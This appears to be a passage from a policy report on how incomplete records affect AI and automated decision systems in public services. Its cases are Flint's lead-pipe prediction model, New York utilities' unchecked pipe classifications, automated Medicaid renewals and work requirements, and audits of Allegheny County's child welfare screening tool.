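The Michigan team's method, ActiveRemediation, has three parts that run in a loop:

1. A statistical model estimates the probability that each home has a hazardous line, meaning lead or galvanized. It learns from homes where crews have seen the pipe, using the home's age, value and location, the old city records and the results of water tests. A further step corrects for neighborhoods with few verified homes by pulling their estimates toward the city average.
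2. An inspection rule picks homes for a cheap check. Crews use a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it up, to expose the pipe for about $250. The rule favors homes where the model is unsure, because those teach it the most.
3. A replacement rule sends the full crews to the homes with the highest probabilities.

The results of each round go back into the model. The inspection step matters most for a city with poor records. In the summer of 2016, the team had verified data on both parts of the service line for only 36 of more than 55,000 properties, and officials had picked those 36 homes because they suspected lead. Hydrovac inspections let the researchers collect a more representative sample instead of relying on old paper records or homes already suspected of having lead.

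The paper reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of nearly 0.92. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hazardous home a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The paper's detailed results give a slightly higher average of 0.939.

The paper also seems to have its error rates the wrong way round in one place. It reports a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but elsewhere it says the model caught 97% of hazardous lines, which would mean a false-negative rate of 3%. The overall accuracy of 91.6% fits only if the two rates are swapped. So the model probably missed about 3% of the hazardous lines in the test and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. This is better for residents than the reverse, since a false positive wastes a dig while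 a false negative leaves a lead pipe in use.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The test homes were a random quarter of the verified ones, so many had close neighbors in the training data. Webb and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that such a test makes prediction too easy, and say they kept neighborhoods separate to avoid this. The test homes also came from the same skewed sample as the training homes.

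A model that ranks homes well by their risk of lead pipes can still misjudge how many need replacements. In late 2016 the team estimated that Flint needed 20,600 to 37,100 replacements. At the time of a 2019 news report, the city had completed 9,448 and had a little over 1,000 left. Vacant homes probably account for some of the difference, since about a third of Flint's homes were empty. The estimate also relied heavily on the first homes the city excavated, and 96% of those had lead in the public part of the line.

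### Hit rates with and without the model

In March 2017, in a case brought by the environmental group NRDC, a court ordered Flint to replace 18,000 lines. In 2018 the city handed its replacement program to AECOM, an engineering firm, which stopped using the model. A further settlement in the case, in March 2019, required the city to go back to it. These changes let us compare the *hit rate*, the share of digs that found a hazardous pipe, before and after. The first row below comes from Abernethy and colleagues, and the others from BlueConduit's *MLive*, its summary of a local news story.

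| Period | Digs | Hazardous pipes found | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 to September 2017 | not given | not given | 81% |
| 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| 2018, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| 2019, homes on the model's list | not given | not given | 64% |
| 2019, other homes | not given | not given | 3% |

A dig that finds only copper cost the city about $2,500. The waste per hazardous pipe found is:

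waste = $2,500 × (1 − hit rate) / hit rate

At a hit rate of 80%, which BlueConduit gives for 2016 and 2017, crews waste one dig for every four pipes they find, or $625 per pipe. At 2017's 70%, they waste a little over $1,000 per pipe. At 15%, they waste between five and six digs per pipe, or about $14,200. The 8,964 unsuccessful digs in 2018 cost around $22 million. Families did learn from these digs that their pipes were safe, but a $250 hydrovac inspection could often have shown that.

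The comparison between 80% and 15% does not isolate the model's effect. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that the model had limited influence on which homes got replacements in the first two years, because those choices were politically and logistically difficult. Much of the 80% is therefore due to officials who chose sensibly with some help from the model.

Flint was also running out of lead pipes. The totals in the news story imply that only about 4,000 hazardous lines were left at the start of 2018, so even perfect predictions could not have achieved a hit rate much above 40% over 10,531 digs. Choosing at random among the remaining homes would have found lead perhaps a quarter of the time. So AECOM did worse than chance, but it was not facing the same task as the crews of 2016.

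The most convincing evidence comes from individual voting precincts. Webb and colleagues used a model trained on data from before 2018 to predict the hit rate in each precinct. In the five precincts where AECOM dug most, the model predicted hit rates of 5% to 35%, and the firm's 1,565 digs had hit rates of 0% to 35%. In the five precincts with the highest predicted rates, 84% to 93%, AECOM dug only 74 times and found hazardous pipes almost every time. The firm had these predictions and largely ignored them. Because the digs came after the training data, they are a real test of how well the model ranks neighborhoods.

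The researchers estimated much smaller savings than the 2018 figures suggest. In a simulation on the first 6,500 verified homes, their full method cut unnecessary replacement visits from 18.8% to 2% and the cost of each successful replacement from $5,818 to $5,196, or about 11%. Those gains are relative to the city's approach in 2016 and 2017. The gain over the 2018 program was far larger because that program was so poor.

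Almost all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in it. Abernethy and Schwartz founded BlueConduit, which sells the method to other cities, and Webb became its chief data scientist, according to a company presentation (BlueConduit, 2022). The 2018 excavation data are public because of the lawsuit, so others can check them, and the material of an excavated pipe is hard to misrepresent. But the founders chose which years and precincts to compare.

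In *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*, the independent researcher Muhammad Sarmad Sohail (2026) found only one validation of a pipe model against excavations, and it was also in Flint. Pierre Goovaerts tested his own 2017 model, not the Michigan team's, against 26,750 excavations. The AUC (another name for AUROC) was 0.9 for copper and for galvanized steel but only 0.6 for lead, barely better than guessing. The AUC for lead rose to 0.8 after he changed the method. Results in the same city therefore depended a lot on the model.

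We also can't tell from Flint whether poor records limit how much a place benefits from AI. Flint's records were terrible, yet it got some of the best AI help of any city, because a national scandal brought more than $100 million, a university team, donated software and support from Google. No similar city with good records got the same help, so we don't know how much cheaper or faster the work would have been there, or whether money and expertise matter more than records. Much of Flint's housing also dates from its heyday as a car-making city, which may have made a home's age and location unusually good clues to whether it had lead pipes.

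### What small systems have done since

Most small systems have had to manage without a university team, though some have hardly needed AI. Lancaster's officials used construction records to rule out neighborhoods built after the lead ban, and filled other gaps with records of water meter replacements. Their revised list, which the state was still reviewing in June 2026, had fewer than 400 unknown lines, down from over 1,700. In Mount Horeb, the water manager found a January 1978 document in the basement that called for copper lines, which let the village rule out lead in all lines installed later.

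Help from people made a difference in both places. Wisconsin's regulators suggested some of these methods to Lancaster and commented on its drafts, and the state has hired the engineering firm Jacobs to help water systems finish their lists for free. Wausau, a larger city, asked residents to upload photos of their pipes or let a technician in, which helped reduce its share of unknown pipes to about 30%. These cases suggest that anyone with time to look could have recovered some of the "missing" information.

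Auburn, Indiana, also used a model to identify about 2,000 lines, and the state required it to check 20% of the predictions, or 341 locations, according to Esri, which makes the city's mapping software. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* presents BlueConduit as a way for communities across the country to do what Flint did.

These tools can work without good historical records. EPA (2025) lists home age, property tax, income, location, earlier test results and existing inventories as typical inputs, and most towns can get several of these from the tax assessor. But a utility must have verified pipe materials for a representative sample of homes. Greiling and Robinson advise utilities not to assume their own records are correct and to inspect a sample first.

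EPA now encourages utilities to use AI to work out which unknown service lines are lead. Its 2026 guidance also describes a simpler method that a small town with no data scientist could manage. A utility can inspect a random sample of its unknown lines and, if all of them are non-lead, ask the state to accept the rest as non-lead too.

Sampling saves much less work in a small system. Suppose a utility wants to be 95% sure that less than 1% of its unknown lines contain lead, and it finds no lead in any line it inspects. It needs to inspect about 300 lines if it has 40,000 unknown lines, and about 210 if it has 400. At Flint's $250 per inspection, the large utility pays less than $2 for each unknown line and the small one pays about $130. This disadvantage comes from size, so it would remain even if both utilities had equally good records.

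EPA also allows small places to use staff memory as evidence. In a hypothetical example from its guidance, an operator signs a statement that they have not seen a lead line in 23 years. The state accepts the statement on the condition that the utility then inspects a random 20% of its lines.

### Predictions that nobody checks

A utility that predicts what its pipes are made of has to check some of the predictions, or errors in its list may go unnoticed. New York publishes how the utility identified each line, so researchers can see how often utilities make these checks. Sohail used the state's data from August 2026 to examine all 153 localities that had classified at least 100 addresses with a statistical or predictive model.

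In 75 of them, every address classified this way was listed as having the same material. That can be correct, since a suburb built in the 1990s should have no lead. For most of the 75, inspections either agreed or were too few to tell. In seven, however, the utility's own crews had found lead in at least 1% of the lines they inspected.

Five of the seven are the boroughs of New York City, which share one water system. The city used a model to classify 43,215 addresses and listed none of them as lead or unknown. In the village of East Rochester, the model classified all 472 of its addresses as not lead, but crews who dug up 557 other lines found lead in almost 10%. At that rate, about 46 of the model's addresses would have lead. The seventh, Troy, had so few cases that the result could be chance.

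Some of this has an innocent explanation. The buildings covered by New York City's model had a median construction year of 1984, compared with 1930 for those where crews had dug up the lines. Utilities may also send crews to the doubtful homes and use the model's prediction only where its confidence was high. After trying to account for building age, Sohail still estimated that 1,150 to 1,450 of the city's 43,215 cleared lines contain lead. This estimate assumes that homes of the same age and area are equally likely to have lead whether or not a crew inspected them. Crews probably went first to the homes they suspected had lead, so the true number may be lower.

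The data are too limited to measure the models' accuracy, because only 66 addresses in the state have both a prediction and an inspection. The models may also label pipes as lead when they are not. In Poughkeepsie, a model labeled 82% of 7,189 addresses as lead, and the city had physically checked none of them.

Local validation is scarce. The typical locality in the study had inspected about one line for every seven it classified with a model, and 23 localities had inspected none, leaving 40,468 addresses with predictions that can't be checked against local data. If a model wrongly labels a safe pipe as lead, the utility pays for a dig and discovers the error. If it wrongly clears a lead pipe, the address drops off the replacement list, the state's estimate of its lead lines falls slightly, and the household keeps drinking water from that pipe.

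## A natural experiment: automated Medicaid renewals across US states

Flint can't show how much records matter compared with outside help. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, allows a better comparison because states run it under federal rules. In 2023 every state had to start checking whether its enrollees still qualified. The states could search much the same databases, yet some renewed most people's coverage automatically while others renewed almost nobody that way.

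The software behind these renewals uses rule-based matching, not AI. But an AI system that checked eligibility would need the same wage and benefit records, and even an excellent model can't detect a job that nobody reported. Some states plan to add AI to these systems.

### How an automated renewal works

States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. During the COVID-19 emergency, Congress paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled. *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, puts enrollment in Medicaid and a smaller program for children at 71 million in February 2020 and 94 million in March 2023. The checks resumed in April 2023, a process officials called "unwinding".

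Federal rules tell states to try the data they already have before they ask the enrollee for anything. Officials call this an *ex parte* renewal, Latin for "from one side", because the enrollee takes no part in it. The National Association of Medicaid Directors' *Ex Parte Explained* gives the example of a working parent:

1. The state's system flags her case 60 to 90 days before her coverage runs out and pulls the information in her file.
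2. It searches the state's wage records, which employers file every quarter.
3. It searches the Federal Data Services Hub, a single connection to federal databases that include tax returns and Social Security benefits.
4. It may also search commercial payroll databases, for which the state pays a fee.
5. If the data confirm that she qualifies, the state renews her coverage and sends her a notice.
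6. If they don't, the state sends her a renewal form to complete.

States can also use records from other benefit programs, such as food assistance (SNAP).

The automated check can renew coverage but can't end it. People who have no wage record, or whose wages look too high, are sent a form. If they don't return it in time, the state must drop them, even if they still qualify. Officials call this a *procedural* disenrollment. An eligible person whom the databases fail to confirm is a false negative, but she can still keep her coverage if she receives the form, understands it and can find the documents.

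### How far states differed

Luke Farrell, who worked on a federal effort to raise automatic renewals, reports in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* that Pennsylvania renewed less than 5% of people automatically in July 2023, while Oregon renewed 86%. GAO instead measures the share of a state's successful renewals that were automatic. From March 2023 to September 2024, that share ranged from 7% to almost 100%.

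States completed 89 million checks in that period and dropped 26.8 million people (30%). Nearly 19 million of them, about 70%, lost coverage for procedural reasons. Some had found other insurance or knew that they earned too much, and others soon re-enrolled. Because states never decided whether these people were eligible, nobody knows how many still qualified, as *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* points out.

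The share of people who lost coverage ranged from 8% in Maine to 53% in Montana. Of the six states that dropped the smallest shares, five had automated more than 65% of their renewals. But Maine had also stopped, for a year, dropping people over paperwork, which would have kept its losses low regardless of its software.

In *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?*, Corallo and Tolbert (2024) of KFF, a health policy research organization, followed the national figures over each state's first twelve months. The last two rows of this table come from multiplying their figures together.

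| | First month | Twelfth month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People whose coverage the state renewed | 58% | 66% |
| Share of those renewals that were automatic | 51% | 70% |
| People whom the state dropped | 38% | 23% |
| Share of those losses that were procedural | 74% | 66% |
| Automatic renewals, out of everyone due for a check | 30% | 46% |
| Procedural losses, out of everyone due for a check | 28% | 15% |

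Procedural losses fell by almost half as automatic renewals rose, but this doesn't show that automatic renewals caused the drop. Seventeen states had chosen to start with people who probably no longer qualified, so losses would have fallen anyway as those cases ran out. States also changed their forms and outreach during the same period.

### Why missing records explain little of the gap

Every state has wage records, because federal law requires nearly all employers to report wages quarterly, and every state has been able to use the federal hub since 2013. So differences in which records exist can't be the main reason automated renewal rates ranged from 5% to 86%. States differed more in whether their software searched the right databases and how it interpreted the results.

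The speed of the changes supports this reading. The share of renewals done automatically rose from 57% to 68% in the seventh month alone. Around then, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, was taking action against 29 states for breaking the rules on automatic renewals. Wage records don't improve that much in a month, but a state can correct its software or change a rule in that time.

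Policy also affected renewals. CMS let 38 states renew people based on older data showing little or no income if current databases listed no income. This raised automatic renewals without adding any records. States that had not extended Medicaid to more low-income adults under the Affordable Care Act dropped an average of 36% of people, compared with 30% in states that had.

States that use data well often have generous policies too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Coverage and Access Changes During Medicaid Unwinding*, a survey of low-income households in four Southern states in late 2023, found the lowest Medicaid losses in Kentucky and Louisiana. Both states used outside databases to spare people paperwork, but they had also extended eligibility and spread their renewal checks over a full year. Arkansas, which had the highest losses, rushed through its checks in six months.

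### The federal repair team

The best evidence comes from a federal team that fixed state systems. In early 2023, Farrell and colleagues from the US Digital Service, a federal technology unit, began visiting state Medicaid agencies. The team of six engineers, designers and product managers spent four to six weeks working with each state, plus a week there in person.

They read the renewal rules as coded in the software, and used data to find where eligible people were dropping out of the automated process. Farrell's examples include systems that calculated annual income by multiplying quarterly income by 12, so a worker who earned $4,000 in a quarter would appear to earn $48,000 a year instead of $16,000. Other systems rejected children because their parents didn't qualify, or failed to use food assistance data that the state was allowed to use. The U.S. Digital Service's *Medicaid Renewals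 Playbook* notes that nobody had closely examined these systems for many years.

Most states pay private companies to run the software, and state staff often struggled to get changes made quickly or cheaply. Having federal engineers present helped. A Hawaii official told the team that the state had made one fix in two weeks and that its automatic renewal rate rose by 15% the next month.

Pamela Herd, Eric Giannella, Jeremy Barofsky, Farrell and Donald Moynihan evaluated the effort in the journal *Health Affairs* in November 2025. They studied California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin, using monthly figures that states had to send to CMS. The data run from March 2023 to March 2024, according to TechTarget's *Study: Auto-renewals in Medicaid prevented coverage losses*.

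Automatic renewals were rising across the country, so the researchers compared the four states with other states and adjusted for each state's policies and trends. In California, the automatic renewal rate rose from 34% to 66%, and the share of people losing coverage fell from around 20% to 9% by December 2023, according to the Digital Government Hub's *California's Journey with Medi-Cal Redeterminations*. Part of that improvement would probably have happened without the team.

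These are the estimated effects, as the University of Michigan reports them in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025) and Farrell in his own article:

| Outcome | Change compared with other states |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic renewals | up 21.6 percentage points |
| All renewals | up 7.7 percentage points |
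| Procedural denials | down 8.3 percentage points |

If all three rates are shares of everyone due for a check, then for every 100 people, about 22 more got an automatic renewal but only about 8 more kept their coverage. The other 14 would presumably have kept it anyway by filling in the form. So roughly a third of the extra automatic renewals kept someone insured, and the rest reduced paperwork for people and caseworkers.

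An effect of 7.7 points is large for this kind of problem. *Navigating Medicaid*, a working paper on a large field experiment in Wisconsin, tested cheap ways to tell people with an imminent deadline that they could get help. A phone call after a postcard or text message raised renewals by 1 point, and changing the wording or format of the written message made no difference. More than 20% of the addresses or phone numbers were potentially wrong. An automatic renewal avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the person receiving a letter and replying. (The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, since the experiment covered only people close to their deadline.)

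### How much weight the study can bear

The study's main weakness is that the repair team did not choose its states at random, whereas the Wisconsin experiment randomly assigned people. Farrell describes the states as lagging ones that became some of the best performers. Lagging states have more room to improve and might have caught up anyway, especially since CMS was pressing states to fix their errors in the same months. Adjusting for earlier trends helps but can't fully rule this out, and four states is a small sample.

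In his article, Farrell lists eight states where the team worked on the ground but doesn't explain why the study leaves out four of them: Michigan, Hawaii, Kansas and New Jersey. If the effort went worse in those four, the study's estimate is too high for the effort as a whole. If they served as comparison states, the estimate is too low, because they had received the same help.

Farrell also helped evaluate his own work. This is less of a concern because the figures come from official state reports that anyone can analyze, and four other researchers co-wrote the paper.

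The study counts renewals but doesn't measure whether they were correct, and a state could raise its count by relaxing its rules and renewing ineligible people too. The errors Farrell describes wrongly blocked eligible people, so fixing them should have made decisions more accurate. But the National Association of Medicaid Directors, whose members run these programs, acknowledges that more research is needed on how automation affects accuracy.

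Even with these doubts, the result is good evidence that records were not the main limit here. Farrell writes that the states "had everything they needed" except the capacity to carry out the work. Six skilled people made a large difference within months, without anyone creating new records. Some of the gain did come from better links between databases. The U.S. Digital Service's *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing health coverage and government workers* describes how the team connected more databases to the renewal system in Michigan, the first state they visited. But those databases already existed, and the states had lacked people to find the faults and make vendors fix them.

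This conclusion may not apply to a town like Lock Haven. Federal law has required employers to file wage reports for decades, so every state starts with fairly complete digital wage records. Permits and water pipes have no equivalent. Skilled staff can get a lot out of existing digital records, but the Medicaid case can't show what they could do where records are on paper or missing.

### The people left over

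Automation changes who has to fill in a form. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people are due for an eligibility check and all still qualify. Of these, 600 have regular jobs that appear in the wage records, and 90% of them would return a form. The other 400 are self-employed or work irregularly, and 60% of them would.

| | People sent a form | People who lose coverage | Loss rate among people sent a form |
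| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No automatic renewals | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
| Automatic renewals for the 600 | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Automation saves 60 people's coverage, but the loss rate among those who get a form nearly doubles. Caseworkers would see a growing share of their cases end badly even though the state was doing better. All the remaining losses also fall on people without usable records, a group that better software cannot shrink on its own. (In the earlier formula for the share of people reached, they are the people missing from the second term.)

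The national figures did not follow this pattern. Among people who were not renewed automatically, the share who lost coverage for procedural reasons fell from about 40% in the first month to 28% in the twelfth. States were improving their forms at the time, and most of the people who probably no longer qualified had gone through renewal early, so either factor could have hidden the effect.

The procedural share of coverage losses is also a bad way to rank states. In North Carolina, 85% of losses were procedural, compared with 70% nationally. But the state dropped only 13% of people, so about 11 in every 100 lost coverage over paperwork, compared with about 21 nationally. Its procedural share was high because it found very few people ineligible, perhaps because it extended eligibility to more adults in 2023. A state could get the same high share by renewing people on old income data and missing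 those who no longer qualified.

### Why work requirements are harder to automate

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid, mostly those covered by the Affordable Care Act's expansion, to show that they are working. The requirement applies in 43 states (counting Washington, DC) from January 1, 2027. They must work or volunteer 80 hours a month or attend school at least half-time, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). States must check at application and then at least every six months, instead of once a year.

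States still have to search their data before asking anyone for proof. Under an income limit, someone with no recorded earnings looks poor and so probably eligible, and many states could renew such people automatically during the unwinding. But under the new work requirement, the same person looks unemployed and may lose coverage because of the missing wage record.

Checking eligibility twice a year also gives people more chances to miss a form. Someone with a 20% chance of failing to return each form has a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two.

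The databases were not built for this purpose. Hartly (2025) of the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group for people on low incomes, describes in *Got Your (Work) Number* how old the databases' information can be and whom they leave out. The National Association of Medicaid Directors describes similar problems.

| Source | How old the information may be | Whom it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
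| State wage records | Up to several months | Self-employed people and gig workers, such as delivery drivers who find jobs through an app |
| Federal tax data | Up to 18 months | People whose work has changed since their last tax return |
| Commercial payroll data | Two to four weeks | Gig workers, and employees of companies that don't take part |
| Medicaid claims (for health exemptions) | Varies | New applicants, who have no claims yet |

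States can also count someone as compliant without knowing her hours if she earns at least $580 in a month, which is 80 times the federal minimum wage. But a quarterly wage record doesn't show how much she earned in each month. Suppose she makes $300 in January, $300 in February and $900 in March, when she starts a new job. Her March earnings alone are enough, but a state that averaged the quarter's $1,500 would get $500 a month and wrongly conclude that she had fallen short.

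Evidence of an exemption can be even harder to find. The law exempts people who are "medically frail", and 32 states planned to identify them from Medicaid claims, according to KFF's annual survey of state officials. That works for a patient with a long history of treatment, but not for someone who applies for Medicaid because she has just fallen ill. The law also exempts some caregivers, but officials didn't yet know what proof they would need for a grandmother who looks after her grandchildren five days a week. They didn't expect to find data on most volunteering either.

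*An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey, which ran from January to March 2026, and focus groups with officials in eight states. The officials guessed that databases could confirm the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees subject to the rules. About 20 million people were in the expansion group in June 2025. If the guess holds for all of them nationally, 4 million to 8 million would have to prove their status themselves. The officials had little current information about these people, so they were unsure how to reach them.

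Of the 43 states, 18 had found new databases to add and 23 were still deciding. The most common obstacles were a lack of time (29 states), ongoing costs (27) and a lack of staff (22). Nineteen states pointed to systems that don't work together and 15 to data-sharing agreements. The first three obstacles support the view that resources limit automation more than records do, but states would use those resources to obtain records they lack, so the two explanations partly overlap.

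CMS offered some help in 2026 by releasing Emmy, a free tool that lets enrollees agree to have their income verified and upload proof of volunteering. But the US Digital Service, which did the repairs in 2023, no longer exists in that form. Its replacement, the DOGE Service, has prioritized reducing fraud.

### Errors in commercial employment data

The most current source is The Work Number, a database owned by the credit reporting company Equifax. Hartly counts 39 states that use it at renewal, and 25 states told KFF that they would use it to check work requirements. Employers send it payroll data voluntarily, usually after each pay period. The data can include hours worked, which makes it useful for checking work requirements, but employees of companies that don't take part won't be in it.

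Hartly also describes cases where the data were wrong. In 2014, California charged a benefit recipient with fraud because the database listed her as an employee of a restaurant where she had never worked. A lawsuit filed in 2024 concerns a Virginia homemaker whose identity was stolen. She lost her food assistance after the database showed her working in Alabama and Florida at the same time, at jobs over 600 miles apart.

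False jobs like these make someone appear to earn too much for a benefit. They could also make her appear to meet a work requirement. Under such a requirement, a missing job would do more harm than a false one. Equifax lets people freeze their reports, and some privacy advocates recommend it, so a worker who follows that advice could appear jobless.

These are individual cases and complaints collected by an advocacy group, and they don't show how often the database is wrong. Equifax says 25 million people were checked through it in 2023, so even a 1% error rate would affect 250,000 people. Hartly notes that the accuracy of state wage records and tax data has not been widely questioned, so the tradeoff is between more current data and more complete data.

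### Where states plan to use AI

Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) told KFF that they planned to use AI for the work requirements. Another 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted AI to process documents and improve data matching, and four wanted it to support eligibility staff. In three states it would deal directly with enrollees, probably to help them find and upload proof.

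Document processing could help people the databases miss. A model that reads a delivery driver's payment history can save a caseworker from typing it in, and perhaps get the driver an answer sooner. But the driver still has to receive the request and find the document. In Wisconsin, where over 20% of contact details may have been wrong, many requests might never arrive.

Better matching may also help, for example by recognizing that two differently spelled names belong to the same person, but it would not help with hours that no employer reports. Two of the six states plan to use AI to search medical claims for codes that indicate frailty. This may find people whom a simpler search would miss, but only if they already have claims. An official in one focus group doubted that vendors' products could verify gig workers, medically frail people or homeless people, the groups that states expect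 to be hardest to verify.

State software may not be ready for much more automation either. Thirteen states could not automatically decide new applications in real time, according to an earlier KFF survey. Sixteen states plan to rely on the consulting firm Deloitte to update their existing systems for the work requirements. An error in code that several of them share could spread, but so could a fix.

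### The states that started early

Nebraska began enforcing the Medicaid work requirement on May 1, 2026, before any other state. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that people there have been losing coverage because of the paperwork rather than a failure to work. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) interprets the state's first figures the same way. In *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, Pradhan (2026) describes an Omaha man who learned he had kidney cancer and shortly afterward heard from a hospital that he had lost his Medicaid.

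We would expect people to lose coverage over paperwork if databases miss many who work or qualify for an exemption, but these losses don't prove that databases miss them. Someone who isn't working and doesn't qualify for an exemption may also ignore the form, and the state would record that as a paperwork loss too. An earlier work requirement in Arkansas produced the same pattern. According to Hartly, most people who lost coverage in its first seven months did so for administrative reasons, including trouble setting up an online account.

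Iowa's Medicaid work requirements followed on December 1, 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Iowa Medicaid work requirements go into effect on Dec. 1*). Other states may now take longer. The Trump administration has given them six extra months before they must remove people for not working, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

Arkansas, one of the six states planning to use AI, chose a more cautious start this time. It planned to begin checking its data in July 2026 and to tell people whether they met the requirement, but not to drop anyone before January 2027. The state can use those months to test its matching on its own residents. If it also takes a sample of the people it couldn't confirm and asks what work they do, it could estimate how many workers its databases miss before any of them lose their insurance.

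## Audits of AI systems that run on incomplete or lopsided records

Arkansas set aside several months to test its data matching before anyone could lose Medicaid because of it. Most checks of AI in public services happen after the system is already affecting people. Such an *audit* compares a system's scores or inputs with outside evidence, such as what later happened to the people it scored. Audits in child protection, city service requests and hospitals have traced many errors to missing records, unusually extensive records on certain people, or models trained on data from another place. Better records would reduce some of these errors and could make others worse.

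### Allegheny County's screening tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Eubanks criticized, gives staff on the county's child welfare hotline a score of up to 20 based on a child's estimated chance of entering foster care. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the tool is not used for reports of abuse or severe neglect, which the county must investigate anyway.

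*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that call workers could already look up hundreds of items in the county's data warehouse but found it hard to use so many systematically. The county therefore introduced a tool that condenses the items into one number, and its guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when that number is very high.

The auditors criticized the design for assigning risk by association, collecting too much data and providing no way to amend past records, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. Youth Today reports that a family's use of county services for mental health or similar problems could add up to three points to a child's score. A parent who paid a private therapist would leave no such record, which is the pattern Eubanks warned about. HRDAG (2023) objects that families with these markers are "forever seen as riskier to their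 children" and have no way to change that.

This audit shows how the designers built the score, but not how often high scores are wrong. Measuring that would require knowing what happened in families the county never investigated. Foster care placement is a poor guide because it rarely happens without an investigation, so a low score for a child nobody visits will nearly always look correct, whatever is happening at home.

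The records also changed meaning over time. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes that this made the tool's training data inconsistent. Three earlier reports about a family may have been a strong warning when fewer people had to report. If teachers and nurses now report more readily, three reports probably mean less, and a model trained on the older cases would overestimate the family's risk. Better documentation could fix this problem, for example by letting the designers train only on later cases.

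### Why audits of the same tool disagree

Over half of all Black children in the United States go through a child protection investigation, about twice the share of white children. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers themselves, reports that one big reason Allegheny County adopted its child welfare algorithm was to reduce racial bias. The researchers found that the algorithm's recommendations were more racially disparate than the workers' decisions.

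If a child welfare screening tool had acted alone and selected about as many calls as workers did, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the other children, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. Workers disagreed with the tool's scores at least a third of the time, according to WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*. A lack of information also contributed to their distrust. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which call screeners knew so little about the tool that they made a collaborative game of working out how it behaved.

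*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions about whom to investigate and in later steps such as opening a case. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in another group over the same period. It also used a triple-difference design, which adds a further comparison to remove other trends.

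Both findings can be true because the researchers compared different things. In this example, the middle row roughly follows the Associated Press figures and the other two rows are invented:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | Other children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| The tool alone | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Workers who see the score | 54% | 45% | 9 points |

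A critic would compare the second row with the third and conclude that workers have to correct a biased tool, while a defender would compare the first row with the third and conclude that the tool helped. The defenders' comparison is more useful for deciding whether the county should keep its current system, and the critics' shows what could happen if the county let the tool decide alone. Two of the three defenders, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in the answer.

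Neither comparison shows which investigations were justified. A smaller gap could come from investigating fewer Black families needlessly or from missing more Black children in danger.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection risk tool, found that racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children, where an investigation is least likely to be justified, was lower among workers who could see the algorithm's scores. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to drop a stereotype they would otherwise have applied to Black children. They found no disparities by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. "Low-risk" here means that the algorithm gave the child a low score, so the finding depends partly on the scores being accurate. The researchers describe the workers as keen on equality and call for tests in places with different staff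 and families.

### Would more records help Allegheny?

The main problem with Allegheny's records is that the county knows far more about some families than others. More county records would mostly add to files that are already long. The county could narrow the gap between families by adding private health and insurance records, but that would extend government surveillance to nearly everyone. Letting old entries expire, or giving families a way to correct them, looks more promising to me. Expiry might reduce accuracy somewhat, since old records can still help predict risk.

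Uneven records matter less when the county uses the scores to offer help. Its Hello Baby program uses a separate model to find families with newborns who might benefit most from services. *AI Mismatches* argues that a moderately accurate model is more acceptable here than for the hotline, because a mistaken offer of help does less harm than a mistaken investigation. Critics are more concerned, because every newborn gets a score.

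The same data warehouse probably produces a different error in the county's housing tool, which helps set priorities for homeless people. The older method asked people questions about their lives. The newer tool, which *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) examines, relies on county records to estimate the chance that within a year someone will go to jail, have a Medicaid-funded hospital stay for a behavioral health problem, or make at least four Medicaid-funded emergency room visits. Someone who has just moved to the county, or who isn't on Medicaid, may have few records and a low score even if she is very ill. Having few records could keep her from getting housing, though it would protect her on the hotline. More complete records would help her, but not the parents who call the county for help.

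### Illinois and the faulty case files

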